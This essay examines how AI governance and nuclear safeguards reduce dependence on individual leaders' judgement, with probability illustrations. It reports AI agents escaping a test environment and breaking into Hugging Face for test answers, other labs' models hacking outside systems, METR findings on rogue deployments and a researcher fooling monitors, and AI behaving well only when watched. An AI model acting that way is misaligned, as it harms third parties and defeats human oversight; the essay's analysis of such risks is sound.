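# Coordination to make the outcome of advanced AI depend less on luck

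## What does it mean for the outcome of advanced AI to depend on luck?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many researchers expect it to come as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that its consequences could match or exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that many now expect this within a decade. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, which would slow any economic transformation.

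The companies closest to building such systems are frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models are among the most capable yet built. Their engineers already rely heavily on AI to write software. Rendall and colleagues think this may be the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If that cycle runs fast, AI far beyond human ability could arrive before states and societies have time to adapt.

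Writers on AI risk describe several routes from there to catastrophe, by which they mean devastating harm to vast numbers of people, up to and including human extinction. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how this could happen: a system might push a flawed measure of success to an extreme, its goals might drift as its surroundings change, or it might behave well only while people are watching. Researchers call work to prevent loss of control "alignment".

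Misuse can happen without such a failure, because the AI does what its user wants. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that in 2022, researchers changed a system for designing medicines to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules that may be deadlier.

The remaining route is conflict between states. In a race, each party develops AI as fast as it can because it fears a rival will get ahead. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make the balance of power harder to judge, so that a government afraid of being overtaken might strike early. The race would also tempt both sides to skimp on safety, which would make loss of control more likely.

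### Two kinds of luck

The chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI depends partly on things that no institution controls. Here, "reliance on luck" means how much that chance varies with those things.

The more familiar kind of luck is who happens to be in charge. A cautious chief executive and a reckless one might take very different risks running the same company, with the same models and staff. Which of them has the job may depend on a boardroom quarrel or an illness, and the same is true of presidents and general secretaries. The effect is larger when fewer rules constrain the person in charge. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, a 2026 essay about nuclear weapons, makes this point about personalistic regimes, where overconfidence and other biases can more freely shape what leaders do.

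The other thing outside anyone's control is how hard it is to make AI safe. This is a fact about the technology that people will mostly discover rather than decide. Nobody yet knows whether ordinary engineering care will be enough to keep very capable systems doing what people want, or whether even the best efforts of everyone working on the problem will fail.

Coordination is any arrangement in which several parties make their choices depend on one another's, from sharing information to signing a binding treaty. It can directly reduce the role of luck in who decides, by stopping one person's temperament from determining the outcome. It can also give people time to work on a technical problem, or information about how hard the problem is, but it cannot make a hard problem easy.

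### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented, and serve only to keep apart two questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose that two leaders are equally likely to be in charge when the critical decisions come. Under the careful one the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and under the reckless one it is 30%. Before anyone knows who will lead, the risk is the average of the two:

½ × 2% + ½ × 30% = 16%

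Now suppose a rule binds whoever leads, so that the risk is 16% under either leader. The outcome no longer depends on who leads, but the average risk is unchanged, so the world is no safer. A rule that brings the risk to 10% under either leader removes the dependence and also lowers the average. A third rule might leave the risk at 2% under the careful leader and lower it to 14% under the reckless one. The average is then 8%, so this rule is safer than the 10% rule, even though the outcome still depends on who leads.

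A coin toss between a 2% and a 30% chance of catastrophe carries the same total risk as a fixed 16% chance. But the gap between 2% and 30% shows how much decisions matter. If a careful leader can get the risk down to 2%, then most of the 16% comes from choices rather than from the technology, and better ways of choosing could remove that part.

The difficulty of the technical problem can enter the same illustration. Let safety be equally likely to turn out easy or hard:

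| | Safety is easy | Safety is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful leader | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Reckless leader | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Either leader, under a common rule | 4% | 16% | 10% |

Under the common rule, the risk no longer depends on who leads, but it is still four times as high if the problem is hard (16%) as if it is easy (4%). Suppose the rule also delays the most dangerous steps for a year, and in that year researchers find a partial remedy that halves the risk in the hard case to 8%. The average risk then falls to 6%, and the outcome depends less on how difficult the problem is. If the researchers find nothing, the delay doesn't change the risk.

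### Where the worry comes from

The fear of leaving survival to luck is older than modern AI and comes largely from the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues open their overview by saying that luck more than wisdom has saved humanity from nuclear war, and that they do not want AI to create another moment when "our survival hinges on luck".

Their example is the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, US warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, which Hendrycks and colleagues follow, the captain and the political officer both consented to fire. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine brigade who happened to be aboard, prevented war by talking the captain down.

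Witnesses' accounts differ from this story and from one another. In the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Vadim Orlov, who headed the boat's radio intercept unit, recalled that Captain Valentin Savitsky flew into a rage and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface, in an account that mentions no veto. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky would have given such an order. Orlov himself thought an accident was the greater danger.

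One of those commanders, Ryurik Ketov, later confirmed that there had been an order, but said it came after the submarine had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, gives his account. According to Ketov, Savitsky came up to the conning tower amid searchlights and gunfire, thought the submarine was under attack, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

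Ketov was not aboard B-59, and none of the others who described the order saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov saw it, but in his only public account, given in 1997, he left out his own role and said merely that after a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft had fired past the boat.

How much luck this involved depends on what would have happened if Arkhipov had been on another submarine. According to Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive, two other officers would have had to confirm any order to launch, so Savitsky's panic alone may not have been enough. But the captains had sailed with spoken instructions to use the torpedo if an attack breached the hull, and they said in later interviews that they never received the US Navy's notice explaining its signals (National Security Archive, 2012). In most accounts, a frightened captain with almost no information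 came close to a terrible mistake, and a level-headed colleague or a blocked stairway helped to prevent it.

The 1983 case is weaker. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over a missile base in Montana probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he reported a false alarm.

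Admirers call Petrov the man who saved the world. Pavel Podvig, who in 2000 joined his co-authors in calling the incident "all but disastrous", now doubts that it came so close to disaster. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Petrov sat several layers down the chain of command, and alerts went up the chain automatically, whatever he thought of them. On a warning, the leadership would have issued at most a preliminary command, which made a later launch order possible. They would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the launch order itself. If Podvig is right, the Soviet system relied on Petrov's good sense far less than his admirers believe. The designers apparently reduced that reliance further a year later by adding a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle.

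The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that some escapes from nuclear disaster were due to luck and not control, meaning safeguards that worked as designed. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House study of near nuclear use that he co-wrote, concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". It found that on several occasions individuals prevented disaster by using their own judgement, often disobeying protocol. Such an escape is not evidence that the protocol works, and a government that counts it as a success for its safeguards will trust them too much.

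Other scholars think the danger has been exaggerated. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge had been prudent, with rare exceptions. He placed the incidents between "not-so-close" and "very distant". The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962. If so, there was no such threat in 1983 either. The evidence cannot settle the matter, because governments still keep part of it secret. The political scientist Andrew Bennett considers the known list of close calls biased and incomplete, and presumes that the true number is higher.

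The sceptics have the stronger argument about Petrov, but a weaker version of the claim about B-59 holds up. Neither case shows how often luck fails. The 1962 incident is still a plausible example of how the character of one officer, whom nobody had put there to play that role, could affect the fate of millions.

### Trusting to luck, and refusing to

People who agree that luck matters can draw opposite lessons from it. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that the world might avoid an AI takeover even without much competent effort. He called this "success without dignity", in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks disaster is nearly certain on the present course. Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10% even if the field working on these risks neither grew nor made any surprising discoveries.

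He argues first that aligning AI of roughly human ability might prove easy. Such systems learn human concepts from enormous amounts of text, and a modest amount of further training might make "do what the supervisor means" their guiding aim. Simple precautions could help, such as training some AIs to expose the faults of others. Second, if alignment does prove easy at this level, safe systems would come to outnumber dangerous ones, and people could use the safe ones to work on the harder problem of keeping more advanced AI safe. These systems might find a cheap solution that everyone adopts, or demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict standards.

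Karnofsky listed the main objections himself. AI might quickly surpass human ability before anyone has safe systems to help. It might have ambitious goals of its own even at human-level ability. A few dangerous systems might do irreparable harm even if safe ones outnumber them. He thought each of these plausible but less than 50% likely. One of his reasons for hope has since weakened. When he wrote, developers used only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. He expected them to rely more on rewarding the outcomes of long tasks, which he considered more dangerous, and they now do so routinely.

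He meant this as a reason for more effort, not as reassurance. He thought the outcome was wide open, so he concluded that every small improvement was worth having. If the outcome were nearly certain either way, a little more effort would change almost nothing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He therefore thinks that people who imagined building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster, were fundamentally wrong. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can become very small. He wants to slow development enough to make those choices well, but considers stopping it both infeasible and undesirable.

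Karnofsky and Amodei disagree less than their metaphors suggest. Karnofsky gives real weight to the possibility that safety is easy (a column in the table above), while Amodei stresses how much the risk depends on choices about how to build AI (the rows). But Amodei also needs some luck, since no such choice makes the risk very small if the problem is too hard to solve in time. He allows for this by saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Whoever was running Anthropic at the time would decide when to draw that conclusion and on what evidence.

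## Which decisions about advanced AI rest on a few people today?

The company that builds a frontier model still makes most decisions about it, usually through a handful of executives. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company's experts assess the risks of its models in a report every three to six months. Two people, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with development or release. They tell the board of directors afterwards.

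The board has a veto in one situation, when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because a model adds little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors, must then approve the report. GovAI, a research institute, describes this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as extra oversight for special cases. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so has a large say in whether a case is special. The same two people propose any changes to the policy, and the board must approve them. Anthropic issued five versions of it between February and July 2026.

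### Training, internal use and testing

An American developer does not need permission to start training a model, and the public usually hears of a training run only if the company chooses to mention it. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, gets equally little outside attention, but it may matter more than release. Developers use AI to work on their own software and to help build later models, so a model with the wrong aims could do serious harm without reaching a customer.

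Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional skill at finding security flaws, internally on 24 February 2026. According to the system card, a technical document published with the model, early signs of its ability worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour safety review before staff used it widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. The model passed, but Anthropic later found oversights in its testing that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. Outsiders learnt of the model in March through a data leak that Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic announced it in April.

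Under Anthropic's current policy, if an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than any model already covered, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days begin when Anthropic itself decides that the model poses such risks.

The best outside view of internal deployment so far comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR focused mainly on agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026),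 the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they do much of their planning in written reasoning that monitors can read.

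This was far more than outsiders had seen before, but they were invited by companies that took part voluntarily. SpaceX's AI division and the leading Chinese developers did not take part.

Companies also choose most of their own tests and testers. Anthropic invited government bodies and other outside groups to examine Mythos Preview. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model could greatly speed up AI research and the published report leaves out important information.

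### Release

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In April 2026 it therefore offered the model only to a small group of partners, who would use it to strengthen their defences. The company said in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. It had judged the catastrophic risks to be low, so a different chief executive could apparently have released the model to everyone without breaking the policy. The restriction probably made the world safer by giving defenders a head start, but it did not make the outcome depend less on who was in charge.

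On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same powerful class, to the general public. Fortune noted that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market just over a week earlier. The timing invites suspicion, but another reason for the change was that Anthropic had added safeguards to Fable 5 and spent weeks testing them with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations.

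Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model for vetted partners. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed that officials were reacting to a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Access was back by 1 July, under what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a fragile truce.

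Anthropic's complaint about procedure is serious, even though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The order showed that a government can take a released model off the market within hours. But the officials did not have to apply a published standard for unsafe models, and other officials might have decided differently. A veto of this kind adds a few more people to the decision, but the outcome still depends almost as much on who they are.

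### Noticing an incident and disclosing it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of which it had never meant to release. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident contains a detailed timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
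|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents leaving notes for one another and using the internet without permission | Word of how much this mattered had still not reached the leaders in charge of incident response by early July |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents probing the internal network during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal server | Staff took the server offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing |
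| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |
| 21–25 July | Evidence from both companies pointed to OpenAI's agents | OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and stopped training the main model involved on 25 July |

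Whoever happened to be on call gave the advice on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Like Stanislav Petrov, who correctly judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, they had to interpret an unfamiliar alarm, but this time the reassuring interpretation was wrong. METR had concluded in May that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, but that was little help here because different people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem for weeks before anyone investigated the whole.

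OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signs. It has since begun to monitor its models' written reasoning, which it believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It is also working on a system that ends a test if on-call staff do not answer an alert quickly. That would remove one source of luck, but it would not help if the staff answered and again decided nothing was wrong.

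Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own. The Decoder reported that it had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised, at least a week after the trouble started, that its own models were responsible. OpenAI then went public quickly, within a day or so, but it had little chance of keeping its role secret because Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their own evidence.

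The takeover of OpenAI's internal server in early July better shows what happens when the damage stays inside a company. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw on 6 July. The public seems to have learnt about the earlier warning signs only when the technical report came out on 26 August, the day Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

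OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the break-in, but not the decisions in late June and early July to carry on.

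Other companies soon reported incidents of their own. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed the first of four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless but had not tried to conceal what they did. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google followed, according to the Indian Express in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

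The dates suggest but do not prove that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the other companies to check their own records or to speak up. If it did, the public learned some of what it knows about these cases because OpenAI's agents happened to attack a company that could catch them.

### Boards, trusts and founders' votes

In principle, directors can overrule a chief executive on any of these decisions, but no board or trust is publicly known to have stopped a model against the executives' wishes.

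The nearest thing to a test came at OpenAI on 17 November 2023, when four of the six directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do it, and three of them had no financial stake in the company. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was also OpenAI's chief scientist and had a large stake. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it too. Within five days Altman was on his way back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

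This episode falls short of proving that a board cannot restrain a frontier developer, though people often cite it as proof. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. The directors had not tried to stop a model, and they explained little to staff. Employees might have reacted differently to a clear warning about a dangerous system. The episode does show that formal authority over a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff and the main investor would rather follow the executive.

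The directors also had trouble finding out what the company they oversaw was doing. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learnt of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

OpenAI's formal arrangements now look stronger. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety work and can halt a model's release under an October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general. But the model behind most of the July break-in was never meant for release, so that power alone would not have stopped the break-in. OpenAI has promised to clarify who can pause or end work after such an incident, which implies that this was not clear enough before.

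Anthropic designed its Trust to solve a different problem, the influence of financial interests on directors. Anthropic says the Trust has five members who have no financial interest in the company and who gain the power to choose and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. They can influence a decision about a model through the directors they choose, by asking for an outside review, or by refusing approval in the special case described above.

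Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, creates five classes of common stock. Only one is for sale, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company for as long as they stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust would take over once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also doubts that the Trust is the right body to oversee AI safety, because it seems to him to be set up for good corporate governance in general.

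Founders have similar power elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who tries to restrain him. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. This control can help safety, because a founder who wants to delay a profitable model doesn't have to fear a shareholder revolt. But it also protects a reckless founder, so the outcome depends more on the founder's character.

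Boards and trusts may have an effect even though no veto is known. Executives may avoid proposing things they expect the directors to refuse, and a board may have delayed a model in private. However, outsiders cannot tell whether boards and trusts are having such effects.

There are three known cases from 2026 of someone holding back or shutting down a frontier model. Anthropic's management restricted Mythos Preview, the US government forced Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI shut down a research model after a break-in.

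### One resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said neither company was developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026) and accused them of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. By the next day the post had more than 115 million views. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it hard to dismiss his warning as promotion for the company.

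Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk changed their tone and called for AI development to slow down. Several chief executives endorsed the idea on 12 September. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) placed this agreement after the resignation but did not claim that the resignation caused it.

There are good reasons to doubt it was the main cause. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced over the previous few months, both because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer as it increasingly helped build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. His essay also contained a three-step plan and a promise to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's. A chief executive is unlikely to have settled all that in four days.

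Others had given much the same warning as Coxon many times without this effect, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The most plausible reading, though it can't be tested, is that the events of the summer had already persuaded some leaders, and that the resignation affected when they spoke and how many people listened. Without it, they might have said the same things a few weeks later, or separately and to less effect.

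Coxon had no authority over any model, and his influence depended on an unpredictable burst of public attention. The executives had that authority all along, and ABC News observed that the leading companies could in theory have slowed down at any time, although competition and the wish to make money discouraged it. The White House Accord, which six companies joined later that month, is also voluntary, so the people who changed the industry's position in a week, or their successors, could change it again.

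## How much safer is a decision that several parties must approve?

At present any one of several frontier developers can take a dangerous step without asking the others. This would be a problem even if all of them were careful and well-meaning, because they would sometimes disagree about what is safe, and the most optimistic one would go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016).

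In one hypothetical example, 20 countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, which affects everyone. Something similar happened in Australia in 1859. Many people could have brought in wild rabbits, but it took only one optimist, the landowner Thomas Austin, who reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

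The idea comes from the theory of auctions. If bidders can only guess what an item is worth, the winner is usually someone who guessed too high. In the same way, suppose that N parties each estimate the value of some step, and that each estimate is the true value plus a random error. Each party acts if its own estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, let p be the chance that a given party mistakenly thinks it good. The chance that all N parties get it right is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

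1 − (1 − p)^N

When any one party can act alone, the chance that at least one of them takes a harmful step approaches certainty as the number of parties grows. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case where the step is moderately harmful and each party has about a 16% chance of misjudging it. With four parties, the chance that somebody acts is about 50%.

In this model, no party is selfish or biased towards action. The parties are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic, and their average estimate tends to be close to the truth. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, so a new developer adds to the danger even if it is as careful as the existing ones. Real developers also want to make money and beat their rivals, which can increase the danger further.

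### Five developers and a dangerous step

The following figures are invented. Suppose that each of five developers wrongly judges a dangerous step safe 5% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent, so that one developer's mistake makes another's no more likely. If any one of them can go ahead, the chance that the step happens is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. If at least three must agree, it happens only when three, four or five of them are wrong at once:

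10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Requiring a majority of the five developers to approve the dangerous step makes it nearly 200 times less likely than letting any of them take it alone, and about 40 times less likely than leaving the decision to a single developer. The calculation counts ten ways to pick three developers out of five and five ways to pick four.

This result depends on the mistakes being independent, which they rarely are. Deciders who rely on the same evidence, tests or assumptions can all make the same mistake, called a shared error. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a flaw in a common safety test misleads all five developers, and that each also errs on its own in about 3.1% of the remaining cases, which keeps its total error at 5%. The chance that at least one developer wrongly approves then falls to about 16%, because some of the mistakes now overlap.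 But the chance that a majority does so rises from 0.12% to 2.0%. Requiring more approvals cannot reduce that chance below 2%, because the flaw misleads every developer who relies on the test.

Approval rules can also block steps that are safe and useful. Suppose each developer, again independently, wrongly rejects a safe step 20% of the time. The table compares the rules.

| Who must approve | Chance of taking a dangerous step, independent errors | Same, with a 2% shared error | Chance of blocking a safe step |
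|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 22.6% | 16% | 0.03% |
| One named developer | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Three of the five | 0.12% | 2.0% | 6% |
| Four of the five | 0.003% | 2.0% | 26% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 67% |

With the shared error, requiring five signatures instead of three lowers the risk by less than 0.03 percentage points, but raises the share of safe steps blocked from 6% to 67%. If safe and dangerous steps come up equally often, unanimity is better only if taking a dangerous step is at least 2,300 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That could be true if the danger is human extinction, but it is hard to believe if the danger is an ordinary security breach. Blocking a step can also make the world less safe, for example if the step would have helped people defend their computers.

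Developers would usually do better to work on the shared error. Halving it from 2% to 1% would roughly halve the risk under majority approval. They could reduce it by using different tests, run by people with different methods, and by recording their own judgements before hearing anyone else's. When METR examined the internal models of four companies, for instance, any blind spot in its methods could have misled people about all four. The desire to go ahead is another source of shared error, because every developer stands to gain from believing that its next model is safe.

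So far we have assumed that the five developers are equally careful. To see how much depends on who is in charge, suppose instead that the head of one company would approve anything, and ignore the shared error. If any developer can act alone, the dangerous step is certain to happen. If three must agree, it happens only if at least two of the other four make a mistake, and the chance of that is 1.4%. If the head of that company were infallible, the chance would be 0.05%. Replacing the worst possible leader with the best possible one therefore lowers the risk by little more than one percentage point under majority approval, but from 100% to zero if that leader decides alone.

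In this example, majority approval lowers the risk and makes it depend less on individual leaders. But the protection weakens quickly as more leaders become reckless. If two leaders would approve anything, the chance of taking the dangerous step is 14%, and if three would, the step is certain.

A unanimity rule protects better against reckless leaders, but it lets one stubborn leader block any decision. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, with the most pessimistic party deciding instead of the most optimistic. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, though they accept that some vetoes come from national interest rather than honest misjudgement.

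### Two people and a coded lock

Nuclear forces have used joint approval for decades. Under the two-person rule, nobody may go near a nuclear weapon or its controls without a second qualified person there to watch. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) reports that almost all nuclear-armed countries claim to have some version of it. The United States also requires two separate launch centres to send the command to fire its land-based missiles, according to a military reply to Congress quoted by Commonplace Facts (2020).

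A coded lock prevents the people holding a weapon from using it until a higher authority elsewhere sends them the code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who has studied these locks, says in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that they were meant to keep control of weapons that were physically in allied hands, and to stop an invading army or a desperate junior officer from using one. He says they were not meant to restrain American missile crews. He also distinguishes a lock inside a bomb from a control on the missile that carries it. The best-known failure involved the missile controls.

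Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, believed that coded locks protected America's Minuteman missiles from unauthorised launch. He was outraged when Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, told him decades later that the locks had been there but "everyone knew the combination". *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros because it worried more about a delay in wartime than about a rogue crew.

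The military denied this, telling Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). In reply, Blair (2015) quoted a 1973 technical manual, according to which the code switches would normally be set to 00000000. The firing checklist had no step for entering anything else. He also quoted the Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 on a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would need one sent with the launch order.

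The manual and the official history support Blair's main point, although he had an interest in the dispute because he had become a campaigner for abolishing nuclear weapons. Before 1977, the crews apparently had all the codes they needed to fire, while the man who was defense secretary for much of that time believed they did not.

The two-person rule was failing as well. Blair says that crew members had long slept on duty, in breach of the rule, and that the Air Force knowingly tolerated this. Real codes arrived when the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant officially letting one member nap. The command then needed another safeguard to replace the rule. If each of two officers independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to launch without orders, the chance that both would try would be one in a million. With one asleep, the chance of an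 unauthorized launch could be as high as one in a thousand, if the other could work the controls alone.

Blair cites a more recent list of nearly 1,500 incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Some were intentional breaches of safety rules, but others were mechanical faults, so the total doesn't show how often the two-person rule failed. There is no public record of a crew firing a nuclear weapon without authority. The safeguards may have worked well enough, or the crews may have been trustworthy enough not to need them. In either case, outsiders who counted the required approvals on paper would have overestimated the protection.

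### One person at the top

These safeguards are meant to prevent a launch without a valid order. They do much less to prevent a launch when a valid order is a terrible mistake, because two officers who receive the same order will probably both obey it, which is an extreme case of shared error.

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule that order. Officers may question whether it is legal, but their questions are more likely to lead to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal. Some analysts estimate that, if missiles were already on their way, the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

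The US president can't launch nuclear missiles alone. In the National Park Service interview *Bruce Blair*, Blair, a former launch officer, says that only the military holds the codes that unlock and fire the missiles. A president who wanted to start a nuclear war would therefore need other people to obey, but wouldn't need them to agree. The protection this gives depends on whether they would disobey, which they are trained not to do.

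The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began partly as a safeguard. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit approval. In the early Cold War, officials assumed that generals would be more willing than civilians to use nuclear weapons. Wellerstein thinks they were probably right, at least through the 1960s. The National Security Council wrote the policy down in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024, according to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*. President Kennedy saw no logical reason for the policy and, according to notes of a conversation he had in 1962, thought that "history had given him this power."

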